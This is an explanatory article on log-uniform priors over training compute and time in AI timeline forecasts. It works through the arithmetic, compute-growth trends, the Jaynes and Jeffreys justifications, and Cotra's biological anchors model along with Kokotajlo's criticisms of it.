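# Log-uniform priors over compute and time in AI timeline forecasts

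## What a log-uniform prior says and how it becomes a forecast

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach some milestone. A common milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic impact like that of the industrial revolution. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, which forecasters count in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). Some forecasters estimate how much training computation would suffice to build TAI (the compute requirement), and then estimate when somebody will be able to run that much.

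Reasonable guesses for the first of these estimates differ by many factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs); going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP is three of them. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best-known of this kind, the distribution over the requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. A forecaster has to spread probability over a range like that before she can forecast a date. Her prior is the distribution she starts from, before she takes the evidence in question into account. A log-uniform prior gives every order of magnitude in the range the same probability.

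### The definition and a worked example

Call the lowest value the forecaster allows A and the highest B. These are the end-points. The prior is log-uniform if the logarithm of the requirement has a uniform distribution between log A and log B. For the requirement x itself, that means a density of

1 / (x ln(B/A)), for x between A and B,

and zero elsewhere. Integrating from c to d gives the probability that the requirement lies in that interval:

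P(c < x < d) = ln(d/c) / ln(B/A).

Only the ratio of d to c matters. The interval from 10^25 to 10^26 gets exactly as much probability as the interval from 10^38 to 10^39, although the second is ten trillion times wider in raw FLOP. In practice nobody needs the logarithms: count the orders of magnitude in the interval and divide by the number in the whole range. (The algebra is the same for a prior over years of research, which some forecasters prefer.)

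For illustration, a log-uniform prior from A = 10^24 to B = 10^40 FLOP spans 16 orders of magnitude and gives each a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. A doubling is 0.30 of an order of magnitude and gets 1.9%. The median is the square root of AB, which is 10^32 FLOP. The mean, or "expected compute requirement", is (B − A)/ln(B/A), or about 2.7 × 10^38 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above the median. It is nearly useless as a summary of a prior like this because the largest values dominate an average of raw FLOP.

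A prior that is uniform in raw FLOP over the same range puts 90% of its probability on the last factor of ten, between 10^39 and 10^40, and 9% on the factor of ten before that. It gives everything up to 10^27 FLOP a total probability of about one in ten trillion. So a forecaster who wants to spread her probability "evenly" has to decide what quantity to spread it over, and her forecast depends heavily on that choice. Whether the logarithm is the right choice is a separate question, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer.

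### Updating on failure

Now suppose developers have trained a system with 10^27 FLOP and it did not turn out to be transformative. The simplest update strikes out every value of the requirement up to 10^27 and scales up what is left until it sums to one. Three of the 16 orders go, taking 18.75% of the probability with them. Each of the 13 survivors now gets 1/13, or 7.7%. In general, after failure at x, the probability of an interval from c to d further up is

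ln(d/c) / ln(B/x).

A no longer appears in the formula. A forecaster who had started her range at 10^10 FLOP would have begun with 30 orders of magnitude at 3.3% each, and would now give each remaining order the same 7.7%. The choice of A stops mattering once the largest training run has passed all the disputed starting points. B still matters a good deal. With an upper end-point of 10^35, only eight orders remain and each gets 12.5%.

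The conditional probability per order of magnitude is the chance that the next factor of ten suffices, given that everything up to now has not. Under a log-uniform prior, it is one divided by the number of orders left, so it rises with every failure, from 7.7% at 10^27 to 10% at 10^30, 20% at 10^35, and 100% at 10^39. It rises because the forecaster assumed from the outset that 10^40 FLOP would be enough, so after each failure the same total probability is spread over fewer orders.

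Ruling out every requirement below the frontier also assumes that a large enough training run would have produced TAI immediately, but developers might need some years at a given scale to find the right design or data. In a 2023 forecasting model, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI instead treated TAI as arriving at random, at a rate that depends on the compute in use. It represented the history as time spent at successive scales: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Under this model, a year without TAI at 10^25 FLOP makes requirements just below 10^25 less likely but does not rule them out. The examples below use the sharp cut-off because it is easier to compute with.

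### From compute to dates

Turning this prior into dates requires a growth rate for the largest training run. If that run grows by g orders of magnitude a year, and R orders remain between it and the upper end-point, the chance that next year's growth crosses the requirement is g/R. With fourfold annual growth, or 0.60 orders a year, and 13 orders remaining, the chance is about 4.6%. If the run doubles each year, which is half that logarithmic rate, the chance is about 2.3%.

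If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a log-uniform prior over the compute required becomes a uniform distribution over arrival dates. With fourfold annual growth, crossing the remaining 13 orders of magnitude takes about 21.6 years. As seen from today, each of those years has a 4.6% chance of being the arrival year, and the median arrival is just under 11 years away. If compute only doubles each year, the same prior gives a crossing time of 43 years and a median nearly 22 years away. The chance of arrival in the next year rises as time passes without success, reaching 8.6% after ten years of fourfold growth.

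Epoch AI found, using data up to 2022, that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since the rise of deep learning, doubling about every six months. Before that, it had doubled roughly every 20 months, a pace that would give 1.4% a year in the example. The projection built on those trends, which allowed for an eventual return to the slower one, put the largest training run of 2025 at 10^25.9 FLOP, with an upper bound of about 10^26.1. This was too low. Epoch AI's overview page estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half an order of magnitude above that bound.

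Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. In the example, that growth rate would give a probability of 5.4% a year. The overview page gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth, which would put the probability between 4.6% and 6.0% a year.

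The overview page still lists Grok 4 as the largest run, but OpenAI used almost 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times piece. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) traces the number to Epoch's estimates. The same series puts GPT-1 at 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018 and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023. Training compute grew roughly 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to Astra, somewhat below Epoch's rate for the frontier as a whole. The 10^27 operations in the worked example are about the same as the current frontier.

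These are outsiders' estimates, because the leading companies do not publish their training compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that such estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and that researchers have no estimate at all for almost all the leading models of the past year. A factor of 30 is only about 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the true frontier were 30 times higher or lower than 10^27, the conditional probability per order of magnitude would be 8.7% or 6.9% instead of 7.7%. An error in the growth rate matters more, since halving the rate halves next year's chance.

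### Price, spending and algorithms

The forecast therefore depends on what drives that growth rate. The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures, which is 0.54 orders of magnitude. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which adds another 0.17. The sum is 0.72, close to the 0.7 that Epoch measures directly, although the periods don't quite match, so the agreement shouldn't be given much weight. Increased spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

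Spending cannot grow like that for long. Epoch AI's 2023 model limited the share of gross world product that anyone would spend on a single training run, with an 80% confidence interval for the limit of 0.0137% to 1.46%. World product in the model was $117 trillion, so the interval ran from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million, which left room for spending to grow by 2.4 to 4.4 orders of magnitude, apart from what economic growth adds. At 3.5-fold growth a year, spending would reach the lower limit in about four and a half years and the upper one in about eight. If spending then stopped growing and chips kept improving at today's pace, the yearly chance in the example would drop from 5.4% to 1.3%.

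Milder slowdowns may come sooner. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips at once, but the supply of chips is also limited. The top laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute, and Epoch AI argues that once they hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If training runs grew only that fast, the yearly chance would be 3.1%.

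The remaining driver is better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for them using effective compute, the number of FLOP that a given level of performance would have taken with the algorithms of a fixed reference year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10^27 physical FLOP counts as 10^28 effective FLOP. Epoch's 2023 model used an estimate of the historical pace from computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. Adding 0.4 to the 0.7 from physical compute gives 1.1 orders a year, which raises the yearly chance in the example to 8.5%.

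The requirement, the end-points and the record of past failures must all be in the same units. The 8.5% uses 2026 as the reference year, which puts the frontier at 10^27 by definition. If the forecaster had instead set her end-points of 10^24 and 10^40 with 2020 algorithms in mind, six years of algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would put today's frontier at 10^29.4 effective FLOP. Only 10.6 orders of magnitude would remain, and the yearly chance would be 10.4%. The forecast will be wrong if it includes algorithmic progress in the growth rate but not in the starting position.

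A forecaster can treat spending, hardware, algorithms and the compute requirement as uncertain, as Epoch's model did by simulation. Each run drew a path for the first three, multiplied them to get effective FLOP in each year, and compared the product with a requirement drawn from its own distribution. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective FLOP had exceeded the requirement by then. With the default settings, that probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch did not use a log-uniform prior for the requirement, but the same method would work with one.

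### How it differs from its neighbours

The usual alternative is the log-normal distribution, under which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It treats ratios symmetrically, as the log-uniform does, but it favours a central value. Many inputs to Epoch's model are log-normal. One is the factor by which a human judge needs more text than an ideal statistical observer to tell a machine's writing from a person's. Its median is 53.1, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are 9.84 and 290, each differing from the median by a factor of a little over five. A forecaster who uses a log-normal needs some reason to think that the middle of the range is likelier than the edges. The advantage is that its tails thin out gradually, whereas the log-uniform gives no probability to values below A or above B.

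A power law has no upper end-point. In its simplest form, the probability that the requirement exceeds x is (A/x)^α for any x above A, where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the probability falls. Given failure so far, the next factor of ten has a 1 − 10^(−α) chance of sufficing, however many have already failed. To match the 7.7% of the worked example, α has to be about 0.035. The match holds only at 10^27, and the two priors differ greatly in the long run, since this power law leaves a 35% chance that even 10^40 FLOP is too little.

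The table gives the conditional probability per order of magnitude after failure at three levels. The two uniform priors run from 10^24 to 10^40 FLOP. The log-normal has its median at 10^32 and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude.

| Prior | After 10^27 | After 10^32 | After 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in raw FLOP | 9 × 10^−13 | 9 × 10^−8 | 0.09% |
| Log-uniform | 7.7% | 12.5% | 25% |
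| Log-normal | 5.9% | 19.7% | 33.4% |
| Power law, α = 0.035 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The log-normal starts lower than the log-uniform because most of its probability is still ahead, around 10^32, and it overtakes the log-uniform once the frontier reaches that level. The power law stays flat throughout. Its density is proportional to 1/x^(1+α), which becomes the log-uniform's 1/x as α goes to zero. At α = 0, the area under 1/x from A upwards is infinite, so no scaling can make the total probability equal one. A forecaster who wants equal probability for every order of magnitude therefore has to set an upper bound.

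## Arguments for the log-uniform prior and where they fail

Forecasters have offered three reasons for giving every order of magnitude equal probability: ignorance of the scale, a statistical rule devised by Harold Jeffreys, and experience with algorithms.

### Indifference to units

A forecaster could count training computation in FLOP or in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP), and the choice shouldn't affect what she believes. The physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, turned this thought into a derivation. Applied to the compute requirement, it has three premises:

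1. The forecaster is completely ignorant of the scale of the requirement.
2. A change of units therefore leaves her with the same problem. She knows exactly as much about the number of petaFLOP as about the number of FLOP.
3. Someone with the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both.

Let f be her density for the requirement x, and let y = ax be the same requirement in the new unit. The density for y is f(y/a)/a, by the usual rule for changing variables. Under the premises, this must be the same function f, so f(y) = f(y/a)/a for every positive a. Setting y equal to a gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/x.

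Jaynes was writing about the parameters of statistical models. In one of his examples, two observers time a random process with watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows the time scale, they should both use the same prior for the rate of the process, and only a prior proportional to 1/rate makes that consistent.

Raising a quantity to a power also preserves the 1/x form. If y = x^m, then dy/y = m dx/x, so a density proportional to 1/x becomes one proportional to 1/y. Jaynes reports that Jeffreys had recommended the form for positive quantities for this reason. For example, if the computation needed to train a model rises as the square of its number of parameters, a log-uniform prior over computation is equivalent to a log-uniform prior over model size, provided their endpoints correspond.

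Other changes of variable give different probabilities. In the earlier example, with end-points of 10^24 and 10^40 FLOP and failure up to 10^27, a forecaster might feel ignorant about the exponent itself and give it a density proportional to 1/exponent between 24 and 40. The next order of magnitude then gets 9.3% instead of 7.7%. Shifting the zero point changes the probability more. If she instead assigns a log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^40 to the computation needed beyond today's 10^27 FLOP, the chance that a total of 10^28 is enough is 24.7%.

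Jaynes accepted that no prior keeps the same form under every change of variable. He wanted to use the symmetries of the problem to decide which variable a given form belongs to.

Premise 1 is false for the compute requirement. By Jaynes's own test, a person is not completely ignorant if a change of scale makes the problem look at all different to them. Imagine that a forecaster is told the requirement is 30, and only later told the unit. If the unit is one FLOP, she will assume there has been a mistake, since a pocket calculator can perform 30 FLOP. If it is 10^27 FLOP, she will think that transformative AI may be a few years away. Her reaction depends on the unit because she already knows a good deal about the scale, including the size of the largest training run so far.

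The forecaster's choice of end-points also reflects knowledge about scale. The prior that expresses complete ignorance runs from zero to infinity, and its total probability is infinite. For someone who knows only that x lies between two bounds, Jaynes restricts the ignorance prior to that interval and rescales it. For a scale quantity, this yields exactly the log-uniform prior. But knowing only the bounds is a demanding condition, because the forecaster has to be sure that 10^40 FLOP would be enough while having no view on whether the requirement is more likely to fall just above 10^30 or just above 10^39.

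### Jeffreys' rule and an event that has never happened

People also defend log-uniform priors as "Jeffreys priors". In a later paper, Jeffreys proposed a general rule whose result is invariant under all smooth changes of parameter, which the 1/x form is not. The rule starts from a statistical model, which says how probable each possible observation is for each value of the unknown parameter θ. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information,

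I(θ) = E[(d/dθ ln p(data | θ))²],

which measures how well the data can tell neighbouring values of θ apart. When a statistician re-expresses θ, the square root of I changes by exactly the factor that the change-of-variable rule requires. Two statisticians who use different parameters for the same model therefore end up with equivalent priors.

The result depends on the model, and people often confuse two of the results:

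- For an event with a constant rate r, the waiting time t has density r exp(−rt). The Fisher information is 1/r², so the prior is proportional to 1/r. This is log-uniform.
- For a success probability θ in repeated trials, the Fisher information of a trial is 1/(θ(1−θ)). The prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which statisticians call the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. This is not log-uniform.

Beta(1/2, 1/2) and a log-uniform prior differ greatly for small success probabilities. Beta(1/2, 1/2) puts 14% of its weight on success probabilities between 1% and 10%, and only 0.06% on everything below one in a million. A log-uniform prior would put equal weight on the range from 1% to 10% and the range from one in ten million to one in a million.

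The 1/r prior matters for timelines because it implies a log-uniform distribution over waiting times. To get the distribution of the waiting time T, multiply its density for a given rate by the prior and integrate over all rates:

∫ (1/r) · r exp(−rT) dr = ∫ exp(−rT) dr = 1/T.

The density for T is proportional to 1/T, so every factor of ten in time is equally likely. This looks like a better foundation than ignorance of units alone. It supplies a mechanism, a constant chance of success per year, and leaves only the size of that chance unknown. (The same algebra works for a constant chance per unit of research effort.)

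The argument gives no forecast for an event that has never happened. If a time t has passed without the event, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, 1/r, by exp(−rt), the probability of seeing no event for that long. The result is proportional to exp(−rt)/r. The exponential keeps the area under this curve finite at high rates, but it is almost 1 near r = 0, so the area there is still infinite. However long the forecaster waits, nearly all the weight is on rates so low that the event almost certainly won't happen within any period she names.

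A minimum rate fixes this, but the forecast then depends on the minimum. Suppose 70 years have passed without the event. If the minimum is one per thousand years, the chance of the event in the next ten years is 5.8%. The chance falls to 1.5% if the minimum is one per million years, and to 0.8% if it is one per billion. A minimum rate acts like an upper end-point on the waiting time, so the forecaster still has to choose one.

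*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), published by Epoch AI, addresses the same problem. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. When the data cover a stretch of time, it is unclear what counts as a trial. In the paper's example, a region has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, the rule gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%.

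To fix this, they model events as arriving at a constant rate r and use the argument from units to give r a 1/r prior. After S events in a time t, the probability of no event in a further time s is then (1 + s/t)^(−S). This works when S is at least one, but when S is zero the formula gives a probability of one that no event will ever happen, which they call absurd.

For that case they recommend (1 + s/t)^(−1) instead, as if one success had already occurred. They derive it first by applying Laplace's rule to ever finer slices of time and taking the limit. They also derive it from a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a method that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. This version includes only programs that output k failures and then successes for ever, each with a weight of 1/k². The second derivation therefore assumes that a success will come eventually, as they note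 all rules of succession do.

The repaired rule gives a forecast, but it no longer assigns equal probability to each factor of ten. The density of the total waiting time T falls as 1/T², not 1/T. After 70 years without success, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten years, 50% in the next 70, and 90% before the total reaches 700 years. Each further tenfold increase in the total has a 90% chance of bringing success if none has come before. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the extra success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

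Invariance to units doesn't require one virtual success either. With v virtual successes, the chance of no event becomes (1 + s/t)^(−v), which depends only on the ratio of s to t, so a forecaster who counts in days will agree with one who counts in decades if they use the same positive v. This is the power law from the previous section, with v in place of α. Jeffreys' rule gives v = 1/2 if the data are a count of events over a fixed period, because the Fisher information is then t/r and the prior is proportional to 1/√r. So even for a constant rate, the Jeffreys prior depends on whether the observer waits for an event or counts events.

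The table matches each prior for a rate with the corresponding prior for a success probability, when the trials are short and numerous.

| Prior for a rate | Prior for a success probability | Virtual successes | Chance in the next 10 years after 70 without an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r | 1/(θ(1−θ)) | 0 | No valid forecast |
| 1/√r | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 6.5% |
| Constant | Uniform | 1 | 12.5% |

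Jaynes derived the success-probability prior in the top row from another symmetry argument, and he didn't regard its behaviour at zero as a defect. He gave the example of a chemist testing whether samples of an unknown compound dissolve in water. If one sample dissolves, she concludes that every sample will, and if none has dissolved, she should be just as confident that none will. In his view, 1/(θ(1−θ)) describes someone who isn't sure that both outcomes are possible, while the uniform prior suits someone who knows that they are.

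Given that distinction, a forecaster who takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible has a reason to reject the 1/r prior. If she rejects it, she also loses the derivation of a log-uniform waiting time. She can keep both her belief and the derivation only by adding a minimum rate, and nothing in the argument determines that rate.

### A rule of thumb for algorithms

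The third argument is specifically about computation, and its best statement is in a comment thread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, had attacked Cotra's use of the computation performed over all of evolution, which he put at 10^43 operations. He argued that the number was irrelevant because human researchers would use computation so differently from evolution. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which funded Cotra's report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he thought it reasonable to dispute 10^43 as a median, but not to dismiss it, because humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

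A critic in the comments asked what would change if the estimated upper limit were 10^60 instead. A defender of the number replied that the gap between current computing and the upper limit would grow from about 20 orders of magnitude to about 40, so a typical order would get roughly 2.5% of the probability instead of 5%. The critic doubted that anyone could legitimately spread probability like that, and questioned whether a method that needs Y times too much compute really implies a 50% chance of a related method that needs only √Y times too much.

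The defender accepted the general pattern. If 10^43 FLOP would suffice for a task and 10^23 would not, that is a "prima facie reason" to guess a 50% chance that 10^33 would. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some known method, however wasteful, would succeed with 10^43 FLOP.
2. Present methods fail at 10^23.
3. People often find algorithms that are many orders of magnitude cheaper than the first one that works, and the cost of one method is often a useful guide to the cost of a very different one.
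4. The forecaster has no other evidence about where between the two bounds the requirement lies.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The defender supported it with classical problems, such as those on graphs, where savings like going from 10^40 to 10^30 operations "seem routine". He thought machine learning was similar, but said that he had much less data there and that the examples were less clear-cut.

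The critic's main reply was that the bound comes from a different method. Brute-force evolution may succeed at 10^43 FLOP, but neural networks might improve for a while, level off and never reach general intelligence at any size. The critic therefore saw no reason why the probability that neural networks succeed at 10^27 FLOP should depend on how much compute evolution would need. Similarly, someone who learns of a slow way to reach the stars need not conclude that a far more efficient engine is as likely as not.

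Another exchange in the thread considered whether an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI should affect forecasts even if nobody will reach it. Suppose every country bans AI experiments more than ten times the size of today's largest, and then somebody proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. One commenter argued that forecasts should shorten, since further research might well find the missing factor of ten. The critic agreed about factors of ten but thought the argument didn't extend to a factor of ten billion, because improvements that large usually come from a new class of algorithm, and the compute required by the old class is then a poor guide.

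The critic is right that the amount of compute evolution used is weak evidence about how neural networks scale. But it still sets an upper bound on the compute requirement, because the requirement covers any method that would work, and evolution is known to have worked at 10^43. The bound doesn't determine how probability is distributed below it. For that, the defender needs premise 3, and the evidence for that premise comes mostly from problems unlike this one.

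Known algorithms also show how the guess can go wrong. Sorting ten billion items by comparing every pair takes on the order of 10^20 comparisons, and reading through the list once takes about 10^10 steps, so the rule puts the median at 10^15. Good sorting methods need only about 3 × 10^11 comparisons, close to the mathematical minimum. The defender would not count this as a counterexample, because he offered the rule for people with no better evidence, but it does show how easily better evidence can override the rule.

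He also made an exception for enormous ranges. If 2^(2^100) FLOP were enough and 2^(2^10) were not, the log-uniform median would be about 2^(2^99), but he would put his own nearer 2^(2^50), in effect taking the logarithm twice. This hardly matters for realistic numbers. Between 10^23 and 10^43, a second logarithm moves the median from 10^33 to about 10^31.4. But the exception implies that the single logarithm is a convention that suits moderate ranges and does not follow from ignorance.

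Elsewhere in the thread, he also said that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. A log-uniform prior that covers both intervals gives them equal probability. His log-uniform rule is for numbers with known bounds, and without bounds he favours smaller numbers.

He thought 20% was a reasonable first estimate for the next four orders of magnitude, based on the bound alone. Those orders run from 10^23 to 10^27, which is about the size of the largest training runs today. If no system trained so far counts as transformative, the rule gave this outcome an 80% probability, so the outcome is little evidence for or against the rule. Sixteen orders remain below 10^43, so each now gets 6.25%, and the median has moved to 10^35.

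### How much the upper end-point decides

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which reviews criticisms of Cotra's estimate for evolution, gives that estimate as 10^41 FLOP, lower than Yudkowsky's figure. A forecaster who expects researchers to be far more efficient than evolution might set the upper end-point at 10^35 FLOP. One who thinks that rerunning evolution would also require a compute-intensive simulated environment might choose 10^50. The table starts each range at 10^27 FLOP and assumes that the largest training run keeps growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

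| Upper end-point | Orders left | Chance for the next order | Chance in the next year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 8 | 12.5% | 8.8% | 5.7 years |
| 10^41 | 14 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 10 years |
| 10^50 | 23 | 4.3% | 3.0% | 16 years |

The highest end-point is 10^15 times the lowest, and the probability assigned to the next order of magnitude differs by a factor of about three. That may be stable enough for someone who only wants to know whether transformative AI is a serious possibility within twenty years, but the choice between a five-year plan and a fifteen-year plan depends on that factor of three.

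A forecaster who can't choose among the three upper end-points could give each a probability of one third. The next order of magnitude then gets 7.7% if the lower end-point is 10^24, or 7.2% if it is 10^10. The lower end-point has a slight effect again because it changes how strongly past failures count against each upper end-point.

The conditional probability also stops rising steadily. It reaches 16.8% after failure at 10^34 FLOP, because one of the three priors has little of its range left. If 10^35 FLOP fails too, that prior is ruled out, and the probability for the next order of magnitude drops to 10.5%.

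## Cotra's biological anchors report and Kokotajlo's criticism

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) built six distributions for the training compute that transformative AI would require with 2020 algorithms. Each starts from a different biological quantity, and she averaged them with weights she chose by judgement. She did not assume a log-uniform prior, but the average is nearly flat on a logarithmic scale, so it behaves much like one. The forecast accounts for later improvements in algorithms separately.

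### Six anchors and their weights

Two of the anchors are direct estimates of computation. The lifetime anchor starts from what a human brain performs in its first 32 years, which is 10^24 FLOP at Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. She thought this too low for a machine, partly because GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, so she centred the anchor three orders of magnitude higher. The evolution anchor covers every nervous system since the first neurons, at about 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP.

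The other four anchors start from the size of the model. Cotra supposed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much experience as a person does in one second. Then

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and K P^α is the number of data points the model needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One of her examples is a model with three billion parameters that runs on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and learns to pick up new video games, with a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training it takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

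The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible and divided that span into three ranges of three orders of magnitude each.

| Anchor | Basis | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network based on brain size, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
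| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network based on brain size, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network based on brain size, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above what the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

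(The summary of the report by Epoch AI swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

Cotra used log-uniform distributions for the horizon length, H, within each of the three ranges and within the genome anchor's range. Training compute is proportional to H, so an even spread over the logarithm of the horizon produces an even spread over the logarithm of compute. Across the nine orders of magnitude from one second to 32 years, her weights assign a probability of 6.7% to each order of magnitude in the short range, 10% in the medium range and 5% in the long range. The lifetime and evolution distributions are skewed bell curves on the logarithmic scale.

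She also lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers could already afford. The largest training run she considered was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, at about 10^23 FLOP. She argued that if that much compute had been enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27 by an amount that shrinks steadily as the logarithm of compute rises. This adjustment is more gradual than the sharp cut-off in the first section's examples. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and she accounted for these losses when choosing the weights.

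### Why the total is nearly flat

The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%. Adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%, at roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The individual distributions are wide enough to overlap, so the combined distribution has no deep gaps between their medians.

The blogger Dan Luu misread the model's output and cited it as evidence that the model made no sense. He thought a sixfold increase in computing per dollar was enough to raise the chance of TAI by 2100 from 34% to 52%. In the model, the chance is 34% with no improvement in computing per dollar, 52% with an 864-fold improvement (about three orders of magnitude), and 78% with a further four orders of magnitude. Luu corrected his post after a commenter pointed out the error. The commenter disclosed being married to Cotra and was apparently Paul Christiano,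 an AI researcher whom Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* named as her fiancé.

Those steps add 6 and 6.5 percentage points per order of magnitude, about what an even spread would produce. The commenter described the report as spreading the probability of TAI over about 20 orders of magnitude, with about 5% on each. He said the flatness comes mostly from the horizon lengths, because uncertainty about them covers roughly the same range as the whole gap between a human lifetime and evolution.

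The 5% reading also nearly reproduces Cotra's dates. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, and that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Together these trends increase effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which at 5% per order of magnitude adds two percentage points a year to the probability of TAI. Her model gives an 8% chance of TAI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, a rise of just under two points a year, with a median of 2052. Between 2050 and 2100 the probability rises by only 0.6 points a year, to 78%, because by then the model's limits on spending and hardware progress have slowed growth. The 10% she assigned to requirements above the evolution anchor adds nothing to these probabilities, because she assumed that TAI would not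 arrive this century in that case.

### Kokotajlo's case for the cheaper end

Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought Cotra gave too little probability to low compute requirements. His first criticism concerned the lifetime anchor. He suggested treating evolution's 10^41 FLOP as a loose upper bound and spreading 85% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between the compute of 2020 and that bound. Each order of magnitude then gets about 5%, for a total of about 25% by the lifetime anchor. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of 5%, even after moving it up by three orders of magnitude.

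Kokotajlo's 25% is the chance that 10^28 FLOP or less is enough, while Cotra's 5% is the chance that the lifetime anchor is the right way to think about the problem. Half of that 5% lies above 10^28 FLOP, and the lower tails of her other anchors lie below it. He also left out her discount for compute levels already within reach. Applying it to his even spread lowers the 25% to about 16%. Some disagreement would probably remain over whether an upper bound justifies an even spread at all, the inference disputed in the previous section.

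His second criticism avoids that inference at first. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he imagined that in 2016 all computers suddenly became a trillion times faster. A project on AlphaStar's scale would then have 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He described five things that developers could try:

- OmegaStar, a version of AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on 30,000 games, as well as on the text and video of the internet.
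- Amp(GPT-7), a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies divide tasks among themselves in large simulated bureaucracies that compete and evolve.
- Crystal Nights, a rerun of evolution in a virtual world. It would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for the original, which he thought experimenters could achieve by breeding directly for intelligence.
- Skunkworks, an automated search through engineering designs using very detailed simulations.
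- Neuromorph, a search over simulated brains modelled loosely on scans. A brain-year costs about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo put the chance that TAI would appear by the end of 2020 in this scenario at 90%, and said it would have been 99% if he had not allowed for his own fallibility. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, since its median is near 10^35. Kokotajlo calculated that even 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 80% by multiplying all the probability below 10^35 by 1.6, the probability of TAI by a little after 2040 rises from Cotra's 30% to 48%.

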